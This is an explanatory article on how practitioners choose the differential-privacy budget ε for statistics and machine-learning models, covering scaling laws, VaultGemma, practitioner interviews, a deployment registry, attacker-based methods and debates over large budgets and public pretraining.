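Much of this practice follows *How to DP-fy ML*, the 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues. It sorts budgets into three tiers, for guarantees that cover a user or a single example per user:

- An ε of 1 or less gives strong formal protection, but often costs large models too much accuracy.
- An ε of up to 10 gives a reasonable level of anonymity for many uses.
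- An ε above 10 gives weak or no formal protection, and developers may need other evidence, such as audits, before they release the model.

DP-FedLoRA's ε = 25 falls in the last group even before adding up the privacy loss over all training rounds. Ponomareva and colleagues still prefer a large ε to no differential privacy, partly because in one experiment ε = 320 cut the success of attacks that extract training text by a factor of 15.

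Ponomareva and colleagues recommend that a developer with a fixed ε and limited computing power first choose the largest batch size and number of passes through the data that the computing power allows, then tune the model without noise. The developer next searches for a clip norm, calculates the noise multiplier and runs a final search over learning rates with the noise on. The noise-free steps have no privacy guarantee if they use private data, so Ponomareva and colleagues advise doing all tuning on similar public data where it exists. If it does not, developers should at least say which uses of the private data the stated ε covers.

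That reporting advice still holds, but newer work has made other parts outdated. In 2023 they knew of only one launched model trained on private data with a published guarantee, Google's Spanish keyboard model at ε = 8.9, and Google has since reached an ε close to 1. They thought it plausible that shuffled batches protect about as well as randomly sampled ones, which the 2024 audits disproved for many common settings. For large language models, they suggested reusing hyperparameters from smaller models because a full search takes too much compute. Researchers can now predict many of those hyperparameters.

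### Predicting the settings instead

A scaling law is a formula or fitted curve that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to training with noise. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. The key quantity is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size, the ratio Google holds fixed when it enlarges its phone cohorts. They then fitted a function that predicts the loss for any model size, number of steps and noise ratio within the tested range.

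To plan a new run, a developer fixes the computing budget, the number of people in the data and ε. Software then lists the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that use up the computing budget, calculates the noise each one needs and picks the combination with the lowest predicted loss. Because the search uses predictions, it needs no trial runs on the private data.

With 10²² arithmetic operations, the predicted best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. With 100 million people and ε = 1, the predicted loss barely improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model has 114 million parameters. Increasing only one of the privacy, data and computation budgets brings diminishing returns, so a consortium that raises only ε may gain little.

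McKenna and colleagues report that well-planned runs need 5 to 100 times less computation than natural alternatives for similar accuracy and privacy. Using the same model and batch size at every ε, as many studies do, loses much of the possible accuracy. Even at ε = 1,000, the best plan is closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for training without noise.

### VaultGemma

Google used a refined version of these laws to plan a much larger model. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The predicted loss was within 1% of the actual loss.

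The noise multiplier was 0.61 and each step used about 518,000 text sequences, so the noise in the average gradient had a norm of only about 0.04C, even with a billion parameters. In DP-FedLoRA, which had far fewer parameters, the noise in each matrix had a norm of about 70C.

The unit of privacy is one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so the guarantee does not cover everything one person wrote. A long document can fill several sequences, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times. The guarantee applies to each copy separately. By the standard rule for groups, seven copies of one sequence would have an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Google also built its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, without DP. Ponomareva and colleagues list tokenizers among the parts that need their own protection if they are trained on private text.

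Accuracy was well below that of Gemma 3, Google's ordinary model of the same size, and closer to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Noise probably explains only part of the gap, because VaultGemma also used the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe. Its factual accuracy follows a similar pattern. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measures how much of each model's writing is factually supported. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2's 39.1% and below Gemma 3's 50.4%. On artificial intelligence topics, it scored 43.2%, between GPT-2's 27.7% and Gemma 3's 51.9%.

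Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never reproduced them, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. The test checks only for copying, not for vulnerability to membership inference.

Google trained VaultGemma centrally, drawing random batches from text it held in one place and using 2,048 of its own AI chips. A federation has little control over which participants are available, and a consortium of hospitals has far less text. McKenna and colleagues leave open how their scaling laws change for fine-tuning, so a group that wants to adapt a language model with LoRA still has to run trials, preferably on public text.

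## What practitioners say about choosing ε

Few groups have Google's millions of phones or a scaling law to plan with, so most have to choose a budget some other way. For *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) interviewed 11 people at seven organisations about how they do this. They held the interviews by telephone between July and October 2016, and each lasted about two hours. The seven were all the organisations they knew to be using DP at the time. Three were technology companies, and the rest worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research.

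### How seven organisations arrived at ε

Some interviewees ran simulations and adjusted ε until the results were accurate enough for the product. Others started from an earlier DP system and calculated the ε at which their own would be equally useful. One team built a threat model to estimate how easily someone could identify a person from repeated reports, set ε to prevent that, and only then checked accuracy. The accuracy was good enough that the team could collect less data. Another organisation used ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which the interviewee called an arbitrary choice.

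Only the approach based on a threat model prioritised privacy over usefulness. This did not surprise Dwork and colleagues, since an organisation's own incentives dominate its internal decisions. They found no consensus on the right ε or how to find it. One organisation was considering budgets of 1, 2 and 4 a year. The strictest budget was an overall limit of 0.1, which was chosen arbitrarily.

Interviewees also struggled to explain budgets to colleagues, especially the rule that queries must stop once the budget is used up. Theorems persuaded few people outside research, so several interviewees used simulations instead, some with sliders. The simulations won support by showing that the noisy results were close to the true ones, but they did not illustrate the risk to the people in the data in a similar way.

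### The register of budgets

Dwork and colleagues proposed a public Epsilon Registry in which every organisation using DP would disclose its ε. The registry would record more than ε because large values are ambiguous. For example, publishing the name and flossing habits of everyone in a database has an infinite ε, and so does publishing only the exact number who floss, though the total reveals far less. Organisations would therefore also disclose the unit of privacy, the ways information could leak, the rate at which privacy loss accumulates, the point at which they retire the data, and the reasons for each choice. Because firms rarely volunteer such details, Dwork and colleagues argued for a law requiring disclosure.

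The register now exists, but it relies on voluntary entries. Before it, Desfontaines's blog post *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, begun in 2021, served as a stopgap. The start-up Oblivious built a prototype of the register in 2024 and developed it further with OpenDP. The live version opened in September 2025, alongside a proposal in *A community-driven differential privacy deployment registry* (Altman, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) that NIST should host it. In 2026, Howarth of NIST presented a timeline with the NIST version launching around August of that year. According to Harvard's engineering school, Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office have entries.

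Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, tested a prototype registry on 16 people who had made or evaluated real deployments. They entered 21 deployments into it from public documents. Each participant used it for about an hour, and one task was to plan a new deployment.

Most participants looked for a similar deployment and borrowed from it, but they disagreed about what counts as similar. Some matched the type of output, others the kind of data or the size of the dataset. One said that having a lower ε than a comparable deployment was a sign of doing something right. Another would aim for the strictest 5% or 10% of budgets, if accuracy allowed. Two participants warned that popular choices may be poor ones. The heart-risk paper, which cited Apple and the census, shows how this can happen.

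Copying is also difficult because the entries rarely include accuracy measurements, so some participants guessed accuracy from population size. One wanted the full set of ε and δ pairs for each deployment, because it is hard to estimate attack risk from a single pair. Participants noticed that the prototype contained few machine-learning models. One suggested that companies may be less confident that DP works for models than for statistics, and so don't report it.

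Organisations also have reasons to stay out of the register. Participants feared that publishing a weak budget would invite criticism or help a regulator build a case, and that an entry might reveal that a company collects sensitive data. If those fears are justified, the weakest deployments are the least likely to appear, and someone who copies a typical entry would think normal practice is stricter than it is.

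### What twelve experts would put on a label

In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked what a privacy label, similar to a nutrition label, should show. They interviewed 12 experts from 10 organisations between May and August 2024. The experts averaged 7.5 years of experience with DP, and most had played key roles in government or industry deployments.

The experts said whether each item was important for the general public and for technical users, but they did not rank the items. The table shows how many of those who gave a view considered each item at least somewhat important.

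| Item on the label | For the public | For technical users |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Unit of privacy | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Deployment model (such as central or local) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Risk measured by attacks | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Accuracy | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| δ | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Clip norm, noise multiplier and similar settings | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The totals differ because few experts discussed some of the items. Only two discussed measured risk, and both supported it. Seven experts said that discussions of DP often overlook the unit of privacy.

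The experts agreed much less on numbers, suggesting values of ε from 0.001 to 20. Five considered values of at most 4 common or ideal, two accepted values up to 10, and one accepted values up to 20 for data with many columns.

The suggestions for δ also conflict. One expert proposed 1/√n for n records. For 100,000 records, this gives a δ of about 0.003, and about 316 people would be exposed in the worst case described in the first section. Another expert suggested 1/(n log n), which gives an expected 0.09 exposures for the same data.

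The experts also disagreed about measured risk and accuracy. The two supporters of measured risk said that people understand a real attack more easily than an abstract bound. But no standard set of attacks exists, and one supporter worried that results for the average person could hide the worst cases. Another concern was accuracy, where one expert feared that organisations would use the figures to persuade people to accept weaker protection.

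Neither of the two recent studies set out to sample people who train models, so they contain only scattered remarks on machine learning. One of Dibia and colleagues' experts said that people overlook how much harder it is to set learning rates and batch sizes when training with DP. The same expert gave 0.1 to 1 as the usual range for clip norms, but Google chose 5 for its British English keyboard model, where the limit applies to a phone's whole update. Another expert found the unit of privacy harder to explain for DP-SGD than for published statistics.

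### Three questions that DP was meant to settle

Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024), three Google researchers, offer an explanation for these difficulties in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*. DP is meant to replace case-by-case judgements about privacy with a theorem. The researchers argue that people applying the theorem still have to make many of the same judgements, because it covers the worst case and real data has no natural worst case. They give three examples.

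Someone has to cap how much one person can contribute, and the cap involves the same trade-off between distortion and noise as the clip norm. If an analyst picks the cap after looking at the data, the formal guarantee no longer holds. The analyst may reasonably think the choice reveals little, but DP is meant to protect privacy without relying on such judgments.

Capping each person's contribution also requires knowing which records belong to the same person, so the organisation must keep identifiers that it could otherwise delete. If it uses web cookies as identifiers, people who frequently clear them count as many different people and get the least protection, although they may care most about privacy. Similarly, hospitals that train a model together would have to match their patient lists to limit the total contribution of a patient who attends two of them.

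Their second example is keeping track of total privacy loss. Analysts often run dozens of exploratory queries before settling on a question. Amin and colleagues estimate that one ordinary session could easily reach ε = 50 or more, even with careful accounting. At that level the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. An organisation could argue that known attacks still fail, but it would then be relying on the attack results, and the guarantee would add little.

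Strict accounting also leads to absurd results. If a system reports the size of a dataset on disk, rounded to the nearest terabyte, ε is infinite because the figure is computed from personal data without noise. Leaving the figure out of the total is sensible, but that requires a rule for deciding which releases are harmless, and DP was meant to provide that rule.

The value of ε also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. An organisation can get a smaller ε by choosing a narrower unit of privacy, such as one day of a person's activity, but this may not protect people any better in practice. Label DP treats only one field of each record as private and the rest as public. If the public fields predict the private one well, people may have little privacy, whatever the value of ε.

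Amin and colleagues acknowledge progress on some of these problems, including private tuning and algorithms that need no prior limits on the data. They want researchers to make practitioners' current informal reasoning more rigorous. They do not settle whether another approach would avoid such questions, and defenders of DP reply that the difficulty comes from privacy risk itself.

### Working back from an attacker's certainty

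Some researchers have tried to replace the choice of ε with an easier question. In 2011, Jaewoo Lee and Chris Clifton proposed setting a limit on how certain an attacker may become and deriving ε from it. OpenMined's *Choosing Epsilon for Differential Privacy* reproduces their method in code.

In their example, a school has four students with 1, 2, 3 and 10 days of absence. One of them, Terry, has been on probation, and the school publishes a noisy average for the other three. The attacker knows all four records and wants to know who is missing. There are four possibilities, so the attacker starts at 25%. If the school will tolerate a certainty of at most r, a safe budget for n students is

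ε = (Δf/Δv) × ln((n − 1)r/(1 − r)).

Here Δf is the sensitivity that sets the noise, about 2.83 days, and Δv is the largest gap between the averages of any two possible groups, 3 days. With r = 1/3, ε is 0.38. The formula is conservative. For the average school year it gives 0.34, but a more exact calculation shows that ε = 0.5 also keeps the attacker's chance of success just below one third. Lee and Clifton search for the largest ε that stays within the limit.

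The result depends heavily on what the attacker already believes. With 1,000 people instead of four, and ignoring the small correction Δf/Δv, the same one-in-three limit gives ε = 6.2, which could let the attacker's confidence rise from 0.1% to 33%. An attacker who starts with better information can also exceed the limit. In the school example, someone who already thought there was a 30% chance that Terry was missing could reach 39%.

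Cummings and Sarathy (2024), in *Centering Policy and Practice*, explain that DP limits how much a person's risk rises because their data was included, while many people care about their total risk. They cite a dispute over whether census tables violate privacy when they help someone infer a person's race from a surname. DP does not count this inference as a violation.

### Comparing the people in the dataset

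Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023), in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, ask the data holder how evenly the disclosure risk should be spread across the people in the dataset. Their method covers numerical queries to a trusted data holder, with one record per person.

1. For each person, the data holder calculates how far the exact answer would move without that person's record.
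2. For each candidate ε, starting with the largest, the data holder adds the average size of the noise to that figure. The result is the person's relative disclosure risk.
3. The data holder divides the lowest risk in the dataset by the highest.
4. The search stops at the first ε for which this ratio reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9.

Suppose an analyst asks how many of three patients, A, B and C, have a disease, and only C has it. Leaving out A or B does not change the count, and leaving out C lowers it by 1.

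| ε | Risk for A and B | Risk for C | Lowest divided by highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 101 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the method picks ε = 0.1. For any count that includes some people and leaves out others, the ratio is 1/(1 + ε). A threshold of 0.9 therefore allows an ε of up to 0.11 regardless of the number of patients, so choosing the threshold is equivalent to choosing ε.

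The chosen ε is itself sensitive. If C were healthy, leaving out any patient would make no difference, so the ratio would be 1 at every ε and the method would stop at the largest candidate, for example 10. An analyst who learns that ε was 0.1 therefore knows that someone is ill, and an analyst who also knows that A and B are healthy can tell that it is C.

Zhu and Castro Fernandez therefore keep ε secret and argue that the noisy answer alone satisfies DP. Their example contradicts this, because the answer also reveals ε. If C is ill, the noise has scale 10, and the published count is more than 5 away from zero about 61% of the time. If C is healthy, the noise has scale 0.1, and such a count practically never occurs. The ratio of these probabilities is about 10²¹, whereas even ε = 10 would limit it to about 22,000.

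A second version of the method lets the data holder publish ε by adding noise to the threshold and the test, which uses a fixed extra amount of the privacy budget. It replaces the ratio with the variance of the rescaled risks. The proof assumes that one person can change this variance by at most 1/n. This assumption can fail when the data holder rescales by the highest risk, because one outlier then changes everyone's rescaled risk. On a standard dataset of 48,842 people, repeated runs could produce an ε anywhere in the candidate range, from 0.001 to 10. Zhu and Castro Fernandez suggest running the method several times and deciding which ε to release, but their guarantee covers only one run.

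Their user study tested whether seeing the risks helps people choose ε. They recruited 100 people online with degrees and a background in computing or mathematics, and kept the 56 who passed a quiz on DP. The study did not require participants to be responsible for real data. Each participant chose an ε between 0.5 and 5 for two queries, aiming to protect people while keeping the answers accurate. Everyone saw how accurate the answers would be at each ε, and 27 also saw the range of risks.

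Of those 27, 19 chose 1.5 or 2 for each query, while the choices of the other 29 were more spread out. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.005), and prior knowledge of DP seemed to make little difference. The study measured agreement, which doesn't show that the chosen budgets were good. A further 20 participants saw the same risks as histograms, and eight of them chose 3.5 or more for the second query, so the design of a chart can considerably change the ε people choose.

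### Stating a risk for a trained model

The method of Zhu and Castro Fernandez does not carry over well to model training. Calculating each person's influence would mean retraining the model once per person, which is 30,000 times for the heart data. With Gaussian noise on d parameters, a person's risk is √(s² + dσ²), where s is that person's influence and σ is the noise on each parameter. In a model with 2.4 million parameters, the noise term is much larger than s. A noise multiplier of only 0.01 would give a ratio of at least 0.998, which suggests nearly equal protection, although ε for that single release would be above 5,000. The formula counts noise in every direction, but an attacker only needs to look in the direction of one person's contribution.

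The rule for repeated queries also suits training poorly. It requires each new ε to be larger than the total already spent, so the total more than doubles with every answer. Starting from 0.001, it would pass 500 by the twentieth training step.

Lee and Clifton's idea extends more easily because its limit on an attacker's certainty holds for any algorithm with a known ε, apart from the small allowance δ. Suppose a group of hospitals decides that an attacker who is initially 10% certain may become at most 30% certain. That requires ε = 1.35. With Gaussian noise, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 100 rounds that every hospital joins, the noise multiplier must be about 28.

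The hospitals could also limit the share of members that an attacker finds at a given false positive rate. Dibia and colleagues report that protection counts as strong when an attacker finds 10% to 30% of members at conventional false positive rates such as 5%. A limit of 30% at a 5% false positive rate gives an ε of about 5.0 and a noise multiplier of about 8.9, less than a third of the noise that the other limit requires. Both limits sound cautious, so the hospitals would have to decide which risk they want to limit before anyone could calculate the noise.

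## The argument that setting ε is not the main problem

The hospitals in the last example could choose a noise level only after deciding which risk to limit. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that this difficulty comes from estimating privacy risk, which any sound method has to do, although critics often treat it as a defect of DP. Cyffers also thinks the complaint "no one knows how to set ε" is harmful because it steers organisations towards methods that never raise the question.

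### Privacy methods without an ε

Privacy methods that avoid choosing ε have a poor record. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and sex singled out 87.1% of people in the 1990 US census, so removing names from a dataset, once thought sufficient, can leave people identifiable. Another older method, k-anonymity, makes each person in a table look the same as at least k − 1 others on certain columns, but applying it twice to the same data can still expose individuals. Cyffers wants to shift the burden of proof to those who claim privacy without DP.

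Cyffers accepts that ε does not capture everything people mean by privacy, so any score has to be read in context. A patient may be happy for a cardiologist to see a cholesterol reading but object to an insurer seeing it, whatever the value of ε. Cyffers compares ε to accuracy, which developers keep using even though few people could say how much accuracy a given task needs.

The comparison with accuracy is only partly convincing. A developer can measure accuracy on test records, and users notice wrong answers, but people rarely find out that a model has leaked their data. A badly chosen ε can therefore go uncorrected for years. Cyffers is right that other methods hide the choice instead of removing it, but this doesn't make the choice easier.

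### What a large ε can still protect

Cyffers also argues that a large ε can protect people when there are many possible outputs. The example is randomised response, the method behind the coin-flip survey in the first section. With K possible answers, a person gives the true one with probability

e^ε / (K − 1 + e^ε)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With two answers, ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) produces the truth 75% of the time. Now suppose that people report their favourite emoji out of 3,790. At the same ε, the chance of a true answer is 3 in 3,792, so the report is wrong 99.92% of the time. To get back to 75%, e^ε must equal 3 × 3,789, which makes ε about 9.3. Many people would call that budget very weak, yet each person's answer is as likely to be false as in the two-answer survey.

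The larger budget also makes the survey usable. With a million respondents and an emoji that 1% of them prefer, the standard error of the estimated share is about 3 percentage points at ε = ln 3 and about 0.01 points at ε = 9.3.

But an attacker who sees a report can be 75% sure it is genuine only if all emoji were equally likely beforehand. If 5% of people prefer the heart, a reported heart is genuine with probability 99.8% at ε = 9.3. An attacker who has already narrowed a person's choice to two emoji becomes almost certain which is right whenever one of them is reported, which happens about three times in four.

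The protection therefore depends on how much the attacker already knows. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) measured this for model training. The attacker knows every training record except one, has a shortlist of candidates for the missing record and sees every noisy gradient. The paper derives an upper limit on the attacker's chance of picking the right candidate and presents an attack that comes close to it. The table shows this limit for Gaussian noise when every step uses all the records, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

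| ε | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing without the model | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.24% | 0.0004% |
| 10 | 76% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 98% | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

Many attackers want less than a whole record. The one in the heart-risk example only wants to know whether a patient has diabetes, so there are only two possible answers. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a four-digit licence plate, which has only 10,000 possibilities. The limit on that attacker's chance of success is about 4% at ε = 10 and 39% at ε = 20.

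Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, used the same reasoning to justify large local budgets at Apple. Suppose an attacker wants to recover, up to scale, k numbers that summarise a photo, and starts with no idea what they are. Under one of their bounds, the attacker has a chance of at most e^(ε − k/8) of producing a list whose cosine similarity to the true one is at least 0.5. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.) With k = 1,000, the chance is negligible even at ε = 100. With k = 40, the bound reaches 1 at ε = 5 and no longer limits the attacker's chance.

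Bhowmick and colleagues intended this protection only for curious insiders, such as employees who can see the updates but know little about the people who sent them. They thought a small ε was essentially the only effective defence against a powerful outsider, so they added a second layer of noise on the server. The argument for a large ε therefore holds for reconstructing rich data, but a large ε protects little against revealing a single diagnosis or, as the NIST test showed at ε = 200, membership.

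### Reasons a reported budget may overstate the risk

Desfontaines takes a more practical approach in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, a post on the Ted blog. In an invented example, a team trains a public model on hospital visits to predict how long patients will stay, and needs ε = 42 for acceptable accuracy. Desfontaines suggests that the team do the following before giving up.

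The team should begin with the accounting, because the reported ε is only an upper bound. A tighter calculation might show that the same program satisfies ε = 21. Desfontaines saw several ε values in a list of real deployments fall after a switch to a better formula for converting from zCDP.

Next, the team can work out what the budget means for smaller units. In the example, a single diagnosis has ε = 2 and a single visit has ε = 7. Three-quarters of the patients visited only once, so their ε is 7, and another 15% visited twice, so theirs is 14. The remaining tenth, who visited most often, have the weakest protection and may have the most to keep private, so the finer analysis is reassuring for most patients but not for them.

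The team can then attack its own model. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, as the audits showed, but attacking the model can still reveal mistakes and give some idea of the practical risk. LinkedIn reports that it used an attack to set the privacy parameters of one of its products.

If ε is still large, the team should ask what would happen without DP. Usually, the organisation would publish anyway, using an ad hoc method with no bound on privacy loss. Desfontaines prefers a large ε to an infinite one. If someone later finds a practical attack, lowering ε will eventually stop it, whereas raising k from 20 to 30 will not stop an attack that breaks k-anonymity. Desfontaines also reports that DP with a large ε has held up surprisingly well against practical attacks, though the data is limited and researchers do not fully understand why.

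This is a good argument for adding noise to a model that an organisation would release anyway, but a weak one for releasing a model that would otherwise have stayed private. Hospitals can usually keep their models private.

### How the same noise can have a smaller ε

Cyffers argues that the pursuit of small budgets causes a different problem, because researchers competing on ε can report a smaller value by changing what it covers. A federated run, for example, has both a local and a central budget. If n clients add equal noise, Cyffers puts the central ε at roughly the local ε divided by √n, the same factor that makes local noise so damaging to accuracy.

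At large budgets, the gap between local and central ε is wider than that rule suggests. Under the exact analysis of Gaussian noise with 100 clients, a local ε of 10 corresponds to a central ε of about 0.7, and a local ε of 200 to about 7.7. A reader who sees only the reported numbers would think the second run's privacy had become respectable, although nobody added more noise.

The local and central ε are both correct, but they apply to different attackers. The central ε assumes that nobody sees the individual messages, which requires an honest server or secure aggregation, and that participants keep their own noise secret. With five hospitals, a local ε of 10 corresponds to a central ε of about 3.8. But if four of them pool what they know, they can subtract their own noise, leaving the fifth hospital's patients with only the local ε of 10. A small consortium should report both budgets and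 name the attacker for each.

Another way to get a small ε is label DP, which treats every field except the label as public. Cyffers, like Amin and colleagues, objects that these public fields can reveal the label.

In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used the trained model to predict the labels of its own training images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, this recovered 86.9% of the private labels with the best method. But the model was just as accurate on new images (87.6%), so it had learned what each class looks like without memorising anyone's label. Wu and colleagues therefore measure how much an attacker gains over the best possible prediction from the features alone. Label DP limits that gain to 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε), which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 46 points at ε = 1.

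Label DP thus satisfies its definition, but Cyffers's warning still applies to how people describe it, because the guarantee covers none of the features. A hospital that protected only diagnoses could report ε = 0.1 even if the model memorised every patient's blood pressure.

A simpler way to lower the reported ε is to choose a larger δ. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that whoever reports the guarantee can pick a δ that makes ε look better. For example, the same Gaussian run has an ε of about 7.6 at δ = 10⁻³, 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 14.3 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

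### The dispute over public pretraining

Cyffers's third example is the most important in practice, because most accurate private models now start from a model trained on public data without noise. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares results on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training from scratch with DP gave about 39% accuracy at ε = 8. Pretraining on 4 billion web images and then fine-tuning with DP gave 86.8% at ε = 1, which matches good models trained without privacy.

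They doubt that such results show progress in private learning. CIFAR-10 is a common stand-in for private data, but ImageNet contains all ten of its classes. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on web images, labels CIFAR-10 with 96.2% accuracy without using any of its training data, which counts as ε = 0. The ImageNet experiment treated a proprietary Google collection as public data and ImageNet, which anyone could download, as private data.

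Hospital records may look little like web data. Tramèr and colleagues cite a large web-trained model that scored 59.6% on a medical image test, slightly better than guessing. Later work that fine-tuned pretrained models on chest X-rays came reasonably close to non-private accuracy, but it did not compare them with a model trained from scratch, so it is unclear how much pretraining helped.

The other objection is that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover people in the public data. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1 and calls the result private. A user called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The number was in GPT-2's pretraining data because he had once put it in a document for the government. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 can reproduce his number. The company's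 ε is accurate, but he would hardly agree that the model protects his privacy.

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) observes that the more the two datasets resemble each other, the better the model performs and the less plausible it is that training on the first without noise was harmless. If a record appears in both, nothing bounds its owner's privacy loss, because the model has already trained on that record without noise.

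It is less certain whether similarity between the private text and the pretraining text also increases leakage. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on language models fine-tuned with DP. At ε = 8, the main attack had an average AUC of 0.78 when the private text came from the same sources as the pretraining text and 0.73 when it did not. But at ε = 0.1 the averages were still 0.64 and 0.61, and a valid guarantee at that level limits the AUC to about 0.53. Unless the training code was faulty, part of the signal must come from something other than the noisy training, such as differences between the member and non-member texts, so the five-point gap at ε = 8 is weak evidence that similarity increases leakage.

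Pretraining on public data remains the best option for most small groups, and the reported ε is valid for the private records. The group should state that ε covers only those records, check whether the public and private data overlap, and test accuracy on data like its own.

### When only a large ε works

If a model still needs a large ε after the team has made the accounting tight and tried other algorithms, Cyffers sees two possible explanations. Private learning may not have succeeded yet on this kind of problem. The developers can then still add noise, provided they don't claim full protection. Or the task may be to learn the very information that people want to hide, as when a company trains a model to target individuals. In that case no privacy method can help, and using DP amounts to "privacy-washing".

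The second explanation is sound for models that need a person's own record to give the right answer about that person. Personalisation is one example, because a DP model must behave almost the same whether or not that person took part. Cyffers applies the explanation too broadly in claiming that an accurate model of advertising clicks has to capture the private signal.

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, distinguish learning about a population from violating an individual's privacy. Studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr S smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, because the inference would be the same if he had never taken part. A heart-risk model similarly predicts something patients may want to keep secret, but it can learn the pattern from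 thousands of other people. If the hospitals need a large ε to train such a model, they probably have too little data or a poor algorithm, and they can do something about both.

### Choosing between 10 and 200

Organisations must still choose a value for ε. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) lists factors a statistics office has to weigh, including the sensitivity of the data, trust in its users and public opinion, and calls for more real examples of rigorous choices. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) also find no standard approach. They propose that practitioners limit an attacker's odds and convert that limit to ε, much as Lee and Clifton did.

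Cyffers argues that the order of magnitude of ε matters and the exact value does not. Two studies give this some support. Hayes and colleagues held ε at 4 and changed only the share of records used in each training step. The upper limit on an attacker's chance of picking the right record out of ten ranged from about 20% to 35%. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Privacy Variance* that language models with identical privacy guarantees memorised very different amounts of text depending on their training settings, and that tuning for accuracy often made memorisation worse. Arguing over whether ε should be 4 or 5 makes little sense when the settings matter this much.

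But an order of magnitude is too coarse for many decisions. Budgets of 10 and 20 are close on that scale, but going from 10 to 20 more than doubles the limit, worked out earlier for the NIST test, on the share of members an attacker can find. Small changes in noise can also greatly affect accuracy. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych et al., 2025) derives tighter bounds on attacks that allow 20% less noise at the same risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text classification task.

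Experts also disagree on the rough size of ε. The values that Dibia and colleagues heard in their interviews differ by more than four orders of magnitude.

Cyffers also recommends converting every guarantee to ε and δ for reporting, since a slightly loose conversion does no harm. Gomez and colleagues prefer to report the Gaussian parameter μ, because a single (ε, δ) pair describes DP-SGD poorly. Conversion can also introduce errors. The formula Cyffers gives for converting μ omits the term μ²/2, which is negligible for small budgets but dominant for large ones. It would give an ε of about 78 for a Gaussian run whose actual ε is 200 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

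The NIST soybean models are a hard case for this advice. At ε = 10 they learned too little to be useful, and at ε = 200 the privacy guarantee was meaningless. If the organisers followed Cyffers's steps, they would look for a better method, such as training on fewer genes, and would not call the ε = 200 model private. But the steps don't settle whether a hospital with the same results should release that model anyway, which depends on how much the model would help patients and how much exposure would harm them.
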